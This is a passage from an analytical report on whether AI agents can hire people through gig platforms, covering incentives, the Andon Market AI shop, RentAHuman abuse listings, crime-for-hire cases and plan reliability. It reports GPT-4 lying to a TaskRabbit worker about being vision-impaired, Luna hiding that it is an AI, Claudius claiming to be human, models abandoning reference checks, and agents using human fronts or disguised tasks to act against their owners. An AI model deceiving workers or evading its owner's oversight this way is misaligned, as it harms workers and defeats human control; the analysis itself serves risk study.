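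Workers with a good reputation have future income to lose, as regular delivery drivers do. An agent would find it much harder to create that incentive itself by promising repeat business, because the worker would lose only the profit on those future jobs, not the full pay. An errand that pays $25 and takes $20 of effort leaves $5 of profit, so it would take 35 future errands to put $175 at stake. The agent is better off hiring someone with a long record on an established platform, who has already built a reputation with other customers.

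That only works if workers can't easily discard a bad record. Someone who can open a new account in a few minutes risks little more than the trouble of opening it. Workers may even earn money directly from false identities. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, point out that a balloon finder who invented his own recruiter would have collected $3,000 from MIT instead of $2,000, and that a long enough chain of invented people would have collected almost the whole $4,000. They found no sign that anyone succeeded, perhaps because the contest was over so quickly. They suggest remedies including certified addresses, ratings and prosecution. An agent can demand the first two if the platform offers them, but it may be unable to go to the police.

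A one-off anonymous hire is the worst case for an agent. The worker has no record to protect, may not be the person in the profile, and will never work for this requester again, so the agent has to check nearly every submission with a method that rarely misses cheating. For a physical task, that usually means relying on a recipient, a detail the worker wasn't told, or another person at the location.

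If the other person is also a stranger, the same problem returns. In Naroditskiy and colleagues' model, whoever passes on a report can pay to check it first, and does so only if the check costs less than the expected penalty for passing on a false report. If 15% of reports are false and going to look costs $25 in time and effort, the penalty has to be at least $167 ($25 ÷ 0.15). An inspector hired for a single visit usually has less than that at stake. The required penalty is highest when almost all reports are true, because the inspector can then say "all fine" without leaving home and nearly always be right. The agent can reduce this temptation by hiding the first worker's report and asking the inspector for a fresh description or a detail the agent can verify.

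Deterrence also depends on whether workers trust the requester to pay. In the example, honest work pays only if the worker expects to be paid more than 80% of the time. After their own unpaid test, Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that RentAHuman stop requesters from closing a listing without paying or formally rejecting applicants. A worker who has gone unpaid once or twice has good reason to ignore the next honest offer or send a quick fake.

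## How well AI agents hire and manage people

An agent that pays its workers can still spoil a task by choosing the wrong applicant, writing down the wrong address, losing the schedule, or telling the worker something false. The fifth premise is that agents mostly avoid these mistakes or notice them in time to correct them.

Sending another worker does less to fix a requester's error than a worker's, because the second worker gets the same instructions as the first. Suppose an agent gives the wrong address for one task in ten, and a worker with the right address succeeds 80% of the time. The first attempt then succeeds 72% of the time. Sending a second worker after each failure raises the rate to about 86%, rather than the 92% expected if failures were independent, because the second worker is sent to the same wrong address. However many workers the agent sends, the rate can't exceed 90%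 unless the agent corrects its address errors.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to other computers. In the test mentioned in the first section, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help getting past a CAPTCHA, an image puzzle. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

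GPT-4 wrote those messages, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit. The model couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions on the site by hand. OpenAI's report on the model concluded that the version tested was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help.

The job also involved little of what makes hiring difficult. The worker could do it online in a few moments, and a wrong answer would have been obvious at once because the website would have rejected it. The episode is good evidence that a 2023 model would deceive a worker when that helped with its task, and that the deception worked once, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could have arranged for a parcel to be delivered across town.

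### A shop with an AI manager

The fullest record of an agent managing people comes from Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that the shop opened on 1 April 2026, and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* dates the company's announcement to 9 April.

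Luna, the AI store manager, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna ran the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

The people it hired are employees with regular shifts, so the case is an imperfect guide to crowd markets. A shop manager can train people and learn who is dependable, but must also keep track of schedules and warnings for months. An agent buying a single delivery, such as one cold Pepsi, doesn't need to keep those records, but it also can't train workers or learn which ones are dependable.

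It is also hard to tell how much of the work Luna did alone. After someone on the discussion site Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* appeared under Luna's name. It describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, and a human "Board" that Luna consults when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. An agent's description of its own work is weaker evidence than the logs would be. The accounts of what went wrong are more informative, partly because Andon Labs published many of the failures itself.

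### Choosing people

Luna advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Some computer science students applied out of curiosity, and Luna reasonably turned them down for shop work because they had no retail experience. Andon Labs' second trial was a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that, to hire a barista, Mona posted the listings, screened CVs, held phone interviews and made the offers, all without human help. So agents could already carry out the hiring procedure in the first half of 2026.

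The best-known mistake came when Luna tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan. The Next Web attributes this to a location menu on Yelp, where Afghanistan would be near the top of the list, while other accounts name TaskRabbit. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents that draws on an NBC News report from April, also attributes the mistake to a system error. An agent that spends an hour negotiating with someone too far away to do an errand could miss the errand's deadline.

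A later case is more worrying because it involved judgement. In August, Luna was hiring a replacement for a worker it had dismissed, and one applicant's record contained several reasons for doubt. Andon Labs gave seven AI models the same decision, three times each. The results are third-hand, from a summary of an article in The Decoder by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. TechFeed also gets the shop's opening year wrong, though its main figures on the dismissal agree with other reports.

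All 21 runs recommended hiring the applicant. The models treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them how the dismissed worker had behaved, 18 of the 21 runs switched to checking references first. Luna then failed to reach any referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway, and again recommended hiring. In the replays, 17 of 21 runs did the same. The applicant missed out on the job only because Andon Labs finally required at least one confirmed reference.

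In these results, the models asked for a safeguard and then dropped it when it became inconvenient. That doesn't show they were worse than people, since many shop managers would also take a chance on a doubtful applicant. An agent choosing among 29 applicants on RentAHuman, many with nearly empty profiles, would have the same reason to drop a safeguard and less information to go on. A fixed condition set by someone else solved the problem. An agent's owner could write a similar condition into the software around the model, so that it can't send an offer until somebody has confirmed the reference.

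### Seventeen late arrivals

Six days before its first hire, Luna wrote an employee handbook. It set a formal written warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts (74%). On one of those shifts, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The same worker also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

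Luna had lost track of the handbook. A language model can work only with the text it is given, so an agent that runs for months has to store its records elsewhere and search for them when needed. If nothing prompts it to search, it can treat each late arrival as a new case despite having a stored rule. Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and acting unprompted. Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, and emailed every employee asking for someone to come in.

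Andon Labs eventually told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the rules and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the handbook but proposed only a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes as formal. Luna went through the whole history only after a researcher pointed out that the worker had already received warnings. It then recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

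Luna's slowness to act matters more for reliability than the fact that a machine fired a person, which was the focus of press coverage. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". Another employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Such weak supervision is bad for the requester, because fear of losing future income deters shirking only if the requester notices the shirking and acts on it. Luna recorded about a third of the late arrivals and imposed no serious consequence for them for weeks.

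The accounts differ on how lenient Luna was. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona together approved all 26 leave requests and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The Next Web reports that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months before the dismissal. The two accounts may cover different periods or count informal messages differently. In both, Luna did nothing that put the worker's job at risk until a person intervened.

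Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal decision with the seven models. Four of them recommended dismissal in all three runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In an extra test, the much older GPT-4o recommended it in only 20% of runs. More capable models were generally firmer, but with only three runs per model, one that recommends dismissal half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of doing so in every run. A short replay also can't show whether a firmer model would have remembered the handbook after being left alone for months.

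This kind of forgetting is probably a minor problem for a single errand. All the facts about David's Pepsi fit in one message, and the job is over the same evening. The risk is much greater for an agent that manages the same people for weeks.

### Eggs, mugs and what workers are told

Some of the agents' instructions made no practical sense. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones on the shop floor. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on similar orders by Mona, which bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers.

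The baristas caught the egg problem because they knew the kitchen and what the eggs were for. A stranger hired only to deliver 120 eggs would have delivered them, collected the fee, and completed the task by any reasonable standard. If an agent splits a plan into small pieces and hides the purpose, as Krook imagines, the workers can't object to the plan or correct it.

Workers can also get stuck when the agent stops responding. The Next Web reports that two customers tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market in June, when Luna was offline. Customers pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, and the employee on duty couldn't take any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The customers spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent failed payment links and contradictory instructions and sometimes didn't reply, and the mugs finally arrived broken.

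A human shopkeeper who had to leave would probably tell an employee to take customers' money and write down the sales. A courier running an errand for an AI agent can also be left without a manager, for example when a door is locked and the agent doesn't answer messages. Permission to handle obvious problems, such as "if the shop has no Pepsi, buy a Coke", is easy to give in advance and keeps the task going while the agent is unavailable.

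Another problem was that Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it might confuse candidates and put off good ones. The OECD entry classifies the shop as a realised incident, citing Luna's false statements about its own actions and its surveillance of workers.

Concealment may attract more applicants at first, but some will leave when they find out, as the reporter with the flower delivery did. An agent is better off losing these workers before it hires them than just before the deadline. A lie can still work if the task is over before the worker has time to question it, as it did for GPT-4.

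The journalist Evan Ratliff, who set up a company run by AI agents, also gave an agent called Megan the job of supervising an intern, after a video avatar had interviewed the candidates. He told Scientific American that it would be "fair to say it went poorly".

### Accounts, money and contracts

Andon Labs signed the lease, supplied the card and became the legal employer of the staff, with guaranteed pay. Luna couldn't have done these things alone. The arrangement protected the workers from Luna's mistakes, but it means the shop isn't evidence of how often an agent would fail to pay wages.

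An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't own property, owe a debt or be a party to a contract. It can usually still arrange a small errand, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software form a contract on behalf of the person or firm using it, even if no human reads the terms. The worker who brings David his Pepsi would normally have an agreement with the agent's user.

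Banks have to check who their customers are, so an agent generally spends from an account that a human or a company opened. An agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet itself, because the wallet needs only a secret key, which software can hold. But the agent still has to get the money, and find a platform and workers that accept cryptocurrency.

An American employer has to register with the tax authorities, withhold tax from wages, usually insure its workers against injury, and check that each new employee may legally work in the country. Someone also has to answer for breaches. Luna once approved a schedule with work on seven consecutive days, for which California can require extra pay, and any penalty would have fallen on Andon Labs. Hiring people as independent contractors, as gig platforms generally do, avoids many of these duties, which is one reason for an agent to use a crowd market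 instead of employing staff.

These requirements hardly hinder a person who wants to misuse an agent, because that person can open the accounts. They are a bigger obstacle for an agent acting against its owner's wishes, which would have to spend the owner's money unnoticed, earn its own, or find someone to act as a front, as the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario do. The first person willing to be a front would help the agent far more than any number of couriers, but would be harder to find through a job listing.

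An agent with nobody behind it would also make a worse requester. If it failed to pay, the worker would have nobody to sue. If the courier kept the parcel, the agent couldn't go to court. Escrow protects the fee, but not a $500 parcel or a worker who falls off a ladder. Workers who understood this would want more money or refuse, and platforms have good reason to insist on a responsible customer. (Criminal liability for an illegal task raises different questions.)

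### Trained operators instead of a crowd

An agent can use a managed service instead of managing strangers itself. A trained human operator takes the request, asks about anything unclear, makes the calls, finds a tradesperson if necessary and follows up when something goes wrong. Duckbill, one such service, advertises a 93% resolution rate.

The 93% resolution rate is far better than anything measured on an open market, but it comes from a company with an interest in reporting a high number, and a resolved request isn't necessarily a completed one. If a customer asks for a table at eight and the operator reports that the restaurant is full, the company could reasonably close the request as resolved without making a booking. A service that mostly handles bookings, returns and calls to insurers could also resolve 93% of its requests and still do much worse with errands that need someone at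 a particular address at a set time.

Even if the 93% is accurate, it describes a vetted workforce, not an open crowd. The company chose and trained its operators and can dismiss them, so they have a reason to make an honest attempt. The agent doesn't have to wait for an applicant because operators are already at work when the request comes in. An operator who handles similar requests every day also knows which questions to ask before sending anyone. All three parts of the formula for true completion should therefore improve, at least for the operator's share of the job. But to get a leaking tap mended, for example, the operator still has to find a plumber who lives nearby and has a free afternoon.

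Managed services therefore let an agent work around its weaknesses as an employer. An operator would have questioned the 120 eggs and noticed that the painter was in Afghanistan. But the agent then depends on an experienced person who sees the whole request and may want to know what it is for. This could be a serious problem for an agent with something to hide, though not for an ordinary customer.

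### How quickly the evidence ages

Luna has run on more than one model. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. Andon Labs probably opened the shop with Sonnet 4.6 and later switched to Opus 4.8, but the reports don't confirm this. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December 2026, includes a photograph of a screen in the shop that lists Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models now available.

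The errors from April are therefore weak evidence about how an agent would perform today. Newer models misread website menus less often, so another mistake like the painter in Afghanistan is unlikely. The lenient hiring is stronger evidence. It appeared in every run of all seven models in August, including those that were firmest about the dismissal, so greater capability had not fixed it by then.

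An earlier experiment, Project Vend, also suggests that some weaknesses last longer than others. Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. At first it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A second phase added a newer model, a customer database, stock-keeping tools and payment links. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Because the model and the tools changed together, it isn't clear which of them fixed the finances. Some of the fixes Luna needed were ordinary software, such as a calendar that brings up the rota each morning and a counter that brings up the handbook after a third late arrival.

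Better agents would still depend on workers. The illustrative errand from the first section succeeds about 65% of the time with a competent requester. If the agent's own mistakes ruin one task in ten, the rate falls to about 58%. If they ruin only one in a hundred, it is about 64%. To raise the rate further, the agent has to get more reliable work from people by choosing workers with longer records, writing clearer instructions or paying more. It can do some of this, but a better model won't increase the number of workers in a small town.

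The most useful new evidence would come from agents that repeatedly hire strangers for physical work, with every failure counted. So far there are isolated successes. Semafor, citing WIRED, reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. RentAHuman says on its Y Combinator page that its AI-managed laundromat is a way to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. That is close to the right experiment, but the company gives no results and would have a commercial interest in any it reported.

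## Tasks that look suspicious or are illegal

The sixth premise is that hiring works just as well when the agent or its user has something to hide as when they don't, such as when an agent orders more beer for a convention. A worker, platform or bystander might refuse a suspicious or illegal task, or report it.

A harmless task looks harmless and has no harmful purpose. A disguised task also looks harmless but has a harmful purpose, as when a burglar pays someone to find out when a shop closes. An openly illegal task is one the worker can recognise as a crime, such as setting fire to the shop.

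The success rates in the earlier sections describe harmless tasks. They should also hold for a disguised task, as long as nobody sees through it, because the worker sees the same offer at the same pay. An openly illegal task puts off most people who would have worked honestly. Those who still apply may be willing to commit the crime, or they may have misread the offer, plan to keep the money and do nothing, or work for the police. Posting real crimes to compare these groups would be unethical, so the evidence comes from listings, arrests and scams.

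### Six kinds of abuse on RentAHuman

For Mehta and Deshkumar's study of RentAHuman in February 2026, two people separately read all 303 listings, marked those relevant to security, and sorted them into six classes of abuse. They disagreed about whether 24 listings were relevant, so they discussed these and left out any they still couldn't agree on.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker | Most places on one listing |
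|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 |

Most of these tasks are online fraud. Even in the reconnaissance class, which comes closest to physical action, seven of the 12 listings were requests to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The coders also marked the task of delivering David's cold Pepsi as relevant to security. A more worrying task was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face.

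Mehta and Deshkumar included such mild tasks because a request to check opening hours looks the same however the answer will be used. For the same reason, nobody can count disguised tasks by reading listings. The 12 reconnaissance listings could include several harmful plans or none.

After the coding, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules based on signs such as requests to create accounts, contact details outside the platform, or many places at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings (17.2%), 51 of them correctly. Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain why they count 51 abusive listings in this test when the six classes add up to only 35.

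The test probably makes screening look easier than it is. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after the listings were coded, which kept the rules from influencing the coders but also let the researchers fit the rules to labels they already knew. A fair test would use new listings. They also left obvious spam and test posts out of the count of false alarms, and they describe the rules as a minimum that a careful poster could evade.

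The rule that flags low-paid jobs covering many places accounted for 34 of the 51 correct flags, so the screening worked mainly on bulk jobs. It would have much less evidence for flagging a single errand at a normal price, and none of the seven rules specifically checks for reconnaissance.

### From applications to acts

Mehta and Deshkumar argue that these markets remove the difficulty of recruiting accomplices, and the application counts partly support this. The median listing received 29 applications, but one account-creation listing received 87, the request for help with login codes 79, a listing connected with posing as someone else 72, and an offer to pay for verified financial accounts 35. Among the suspicious listings for which they give a count, only another account-creation job received few applications (eight).

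Strangers on older markets did complete some illegal online work. Mehta and Deshkumar cite two studies from 2011 and 2012 which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating fake accounts. Another study they cite found that underground merchants had registered 10% to 20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, and had earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months. Abuse on this scale existed long before AI agents could hire anyone, and the share was higher on Freelancer.com than on RentAHuman.

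But applications don't show that anyone did the work. Applying takes little effort, and some applicants may not have read the listing closely or meant to do the job. Only about a sixth of the February listings recorded a hire, and the study doesn't report hires for each class of abuse or measure harm to anyone. Becher reported in March that RentAHuman's co-founder Patricia Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500, but that total doesn't show what the jobs were.

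The Twitter accounts are also weak evidence about physical crimes, because a buyer can check an account more easily than a physical crime, by logging in. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore have good evidence that a requester can find applicants for dubious work on an open website, but not that the requester can get a physical crime done there.

### What platforms check and who reports

In February, RentAHuman seemed not to moderate what people posted. Listings that openly asked for 100 fraudulent accounts stayed up for their full duration, and several problematic listings carried the platform's "certified" badge.

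RentAHuman has also described handling disputes by hand and using paid verification to reduce scams, according to a WIRED report that Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* relays. RentAHuman's homepage mentions profile verification, escrow, and the requester's review of the proof. The page invites visitors to "post anything" and gives no rules on what a task may involve, though the company could have such rules elsewhere or screen listings without advertising it.

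These checks mostly concern the worker, but the danger in a disguised task comes from the requester. A woman using the name Catherine described the difference in *There was a request for sex, but that's not my field* (2026). She paid $9.99 for verification and was offered $50 the same day to download a game and enter a code. Her antivirus program warned her about the file, and she refused to continue. Two days later she recognised the same task from an account with a different name. When a third offer also involved downloading a file, she concluded that the site was unsafe. This is one worker's account, but it shows that repeating a task can make it more suspicious.

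RentAHuman does automatically block some people based on their location. The Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary learned during registration that bounties were not available in his country. This filter does not identify harmful tasks.

Other marketplaces describe stricter rules. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bans customers from requesting unlawful tasks and workers from offering or taking part in them, and either can lose their account for a violation. Upwork's *Building the World’s Most Trusted Work Marketplace* describes training AI models with the goal of removing illegitimate job posts within seconds, before any freelancer sees them. Neither document reports how often listings are missed or wrongly removed.

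According to Terac's *Opportunity Policy*, AI software checks every listing at launch against a list of bans that includes violence, weapons trafficking and financial fraud. The software reads what participants see, such as the description, instructions, links and screening questions. That should catch many openly illegal tasks, but a disguised task can get past both the software and the worker because its harmful purpose isn't in the text. A platform can catch more of these by comparing all the tasks from one requester, which no single worker can see.

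Workers and visitors may also notice what is happening and report it. Mechanical Turk had a "Report this HIT" link beside its tasks, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* allowed Amazon to block a transaction and withhold the money.

A public listing can have a large audience. The median RentAHuman listing in February had 695 views. If each view carried a one-in-1,000 chance that the viewer would report the listing, and the viewers decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be

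1 − 0.999^695 ≈ 0.50

At one in 10,000 it would be about 7%. Both reporting rates are invented, and some views may have come from software or repeat visitors. But unlike a harmless task, an openly illegal one becomes more likely to be reported, as well as more likely to be taken, as more people see it. A report also has to reach someone who acts on it, and the fraudulent listings that stayed up in February suggest that RentAHuman often had nobody doing so.

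### Fires and murders ordered online

People have been paying strangers to commit violence for longer than AI agents have, and human requesters are the nearest available comparison.

In April 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a taskforce called GRIMM against criminal groups that recruit people online, many of them teenagers, to carry out attacks. It reported 193 arrests in the first six months. Of those arrested, 63 had allegedly carried out or planned violence, 84 were recruiters, 40 had helped in other ways, and six had ordered attacks.

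These figures show that strangers accept such work and that police catch many of them. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many attacks the groups tried to buy. The large number of recruiters suggests that finding willing people took considerable effort, some of which software could do. But a criminal group can threaten a person who takes the money and does nothing, which would be much harder for an anonymous agent.

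A crime can succeed and still lead to an arrest that prevents the next one. In March 2024, a group of men burned a warehouse in Leyton, London, that held supplies for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Dylan Earl, a British man in contact with Russia's Wagner group through Telegram, organised the fire. His contact then complained that Earl had acted without approval and refused to pay him for it. Police arrested Earl before he could carry out further plans against a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

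Online murder-for-hire has a much worse record. *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2022) studied advertisements for killings and other violence, but an advertisement doesn't show that anyone will do what it offers. In the podcast *Kill List* (2024), the journalist Carl Miller describes orders he obtained from a murder-for-hire site on the dark web. His team gave 175 of the orders to the police. The site was a scam that took customers' money and killed nobody, but the customers' intentions were real, and the investigation led to more than two dozen convictions.

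An earlier scam site, Besa Mafia, took thousands of dollars in bitcoin from Stephen Allwine, a Minnesota man who wanted his wife killed. When no killer came, he murdered her himself in November 2016. An AI agent that lost its money to the same scam couldn't commit the murder itself and would have to find somebody else to do it.

All of these records are biased. Prosecuted cases include many plots that failed because the person hired was an undercover officer or told the police. They leave out successful crimes whose organiser was never found, and counts of attacks leave out fires that look like accidents. Both gaps make buying crime look less reliable than it is. But the records also miss plots in which the hired person vanished with the money, since few buyers will report the theft, and this gap makes buying crime look more reliable.

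The same court files can fit very different success rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the courts have seen 25 commissioned attacks, of which five were completed and 20 foiled, a success rate of 20%. The true total might be 50 commissions, with ten completed, 20 foiled and 20 scams in which someone kept the money. The success rate would still be 20%. If there were 100 commissions, with 40 completed, 20 foiled and 40 scams, it would be 40%. If there were 200, with ten completed, 20 foiled and 170 scams, it would be 5%.

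Disguised tasks are even harder to count. Someone who told a burglar when a shop closes may never learn that the information was used in a crime, and the police record of the burglary won't show that a stranger helped.

### Why buyers of crime get cheated

A buyer who hires someone to commit a crime can't safely use the escrow, reviews and courts that protect buyers of ordinary errands. To dispute the payment, he would have to tell the platform what he had ordered. An honest review would incriminate him, and no court would enforce the agreement.

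Escrow and reviews give buyers in criminal markets some protection. Mehta and Deshkumar's comparison of platforms lists escrow as a feature of anonymous markets of the Silk Road era, which mostly sold drugs. But the buyer has to trust that the people running the market won't keep the money. Reviews work better for drugs, which customers buy repeatedly and can check when a parcel arrives, than for arson or murder, which someone may order only once.

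The danger to the worker makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a requester offers $1,000 for a crime that takes $200 worth of effort, and the worker sees a 5% chance of a punishment he would pay $50,000 to avoid. Carrying out the crime then costs him

$200 + (0.05 × $50,000) = $2,700

A worker who intends to do the job and weighs the risk this way will refuse. A cheat who can get half the money in advance makes $500 for doing nothing and has little reason to fear that the buyer will complain. At this price, the offer attracts cheats, people who don't understand the risk, and perhaps the police. A higher price would attract some willing criminals, but it would also let cheats steal more. The figures are illustrative, but this problem would explain why a site can take payment for murders without any being carried out.

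Established criminal groups reduce the problem by working with people they know and threatening those who cheat. An agent hiring a stranger from an open market can do neither. It could withhold full payment until it sees proof, but the worker can't sue either and has good reason to demand money first, given that Earl's fire went unpaid.

If a task's criminal purpose is disguised, the worker thinks it is legal, so escrow and reviews still protect the requester and the worker doesn't charge extra for the risk of prison. If anyone buys useful help for a crime from a crowd market, it is therefore more likely to be an ordinary errand than an openly criminal job. The requester still runs the risk that a dispute, a question or a later news story will reveal the purpose.

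### Workers who don't know

Workers who don't know a task's purpose are easier to hire, but they have no reason to keep the task secret. The reporters that Agapie and colleagues hired tried to answer when people asked whom they worked for. An unwitting courier will probably also tell a doorman who sent him. If the harm later becomes public, he may recognise his part in it and take the messages to the police.

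A hired worker who unknowingly helps commit a crime is fairly safe legally. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook bases this argument on the law of innocent agents, under which responsibility passes up to the person who used them. He describes an English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Because she didn't know about the poison, the court held Saunders responsible and convicted him of murder. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately doesn't ask can lose this protection, because the law may treat that as wilful ignorance.

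When an AI agent hires the worker, there may be no guilty person behind the request to hold responsible. If a user asks an agent only to make money and the agent organises a fraud, the user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the agent is not a legal person. The commentary in JURIST makes a similar point about agents that write their own instructions. The person who set the broad goal may never have seen the unlawful request the agent sent to a worker.

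Krook considers five scenarios, including an agent that goes beyond its instructions, a user who deliberately orders a crime, a user nobody can identify, and a team of agents. In each, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. Only the user who deliberately orders a crime is clearly liable. Of the other 19 outcomes, ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party isn't liable.

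The tally makes the gap in liability look wider than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent itself, one in each scenario, and nobody can prosecute software under current law. The 20 outcomes are also not equally likely, so they don't show what share of real crimes would go unpunished. In the simplest case of misuse, where a person orders a crime through an agent, existing law is enough to prosecute that person if the police can find them.

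However, Krook may overstate a user's liability when an agent commits a more serious crime than the one the user ordered. He relies on a 1985 case under which an accomplice was liable for a further crime if he foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence that the accomplice intended to help or encourage the crime.

When the user is unknown, the worker may be the only person the police can find. Krook thinks the police would have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. Workers who expected this would be more reluctant to take vague errands from anonymous requesters, even when the errands were legal.

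His proposed reforms could have the same effect. He would make users and workers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge, make it an offence for users to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and hold developers liable for public harm. Strict liability would give workers a reason to ask what a task is for and refuse if the answer made no sense. That would expose some disguised tasks, but it would also make honest errands harder to fill. For example, a worker asked to bring David a Pepsi might want to know why it had to arrive at exactly 19:30.

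## Plans that need many hired people

Getting David's Pepsi takes one courier, an exhibition takes a dozen people, and Karnofsky's scenarios take far more. The seventh premise is that hiring still works when many people must all succeed, but a success rate that is high enough for one errand can be far too low for a plan that needs ten.

### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a plan has ten steps, a different person does each one, and all ten must succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of true completion and failures are independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

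0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

This rate and the others in this section are illustrative unless a source is named. Engineers have used the same multiplication since the Second World War. In its reliability handbook, the US Department of Defense (DoD) traces what was probably the first reliability model to the German team behind the V-1 missile.

A 90% success rate per step is optimistic for strangers hired on an open market. Students on the Singapore campus completed just under 80% of very simple tasks, and at 80% per step, all ten steps of a plan succeed only 11% of the time. At 65%, the errand rate in the first section's example, they all succeed about 1% of the time. A ten-step plan needs about 99% reliability at each step to have a 90% chance of success overall.

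Multiplying also assumes that a step is as easy within a long plan as it is alone, which may not be true of the agent's share of the work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two AI models the same artificial task at two lengths. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. The largest part of the loss seems to have come from the longer lists the models had to read. An agent handling ten couriers' addresses may likewise make mistakes that it wouldn't make with one.

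### Two workers for each step

If the agent hires two people for each step and either one is enough, a step fails only when both do:

1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

The plan's chance of success rises from 35% to 90% for twice the wages, but only if the two workers fail independently. SaRS, a British society for safety and reliability engineers, gives the example of a student who takes two calculators of the same design into an exam. The second helps if the first breaks, but a design error would make both give the same wrong answer. Engineers calculate the reliability of such a pair by adding an extra step that fails if the shared fault occurs.

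Suppose half of each step's failures have a cause that both workers share, such as a wrong address from the agent. The shared cause ruins the step 5% of the time, and each worker has a separate 5% chance of failing, so one worker alone would still fail just under 10% of the time. With two workers,

0.95 × (1 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.9476, and 0.9476^10 ≈ 0.58

Hiring a third worker for each step raises the plan's chance of success to only about 60%. More workers can't raise it noticeably, because each of the ten steps has at most a 95% chance of success, and 0.95^10 is also about 60%.

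For a given failure rate per step, a plan is more likely to succeed when some failures share a cause and so happen together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the platform closes the agent's account and stops all ten steps, and each worker again has a separate 5% chance of failing. With one worker per step, the plan succeeds about 57% of the time (0.95 × 0.95^10), compared with 35% before, although each step is about as likely to fail. With two workers per step, it succeeds 93% of the time. An analyst therefore needs to know which failures happen together as well as how common they are.

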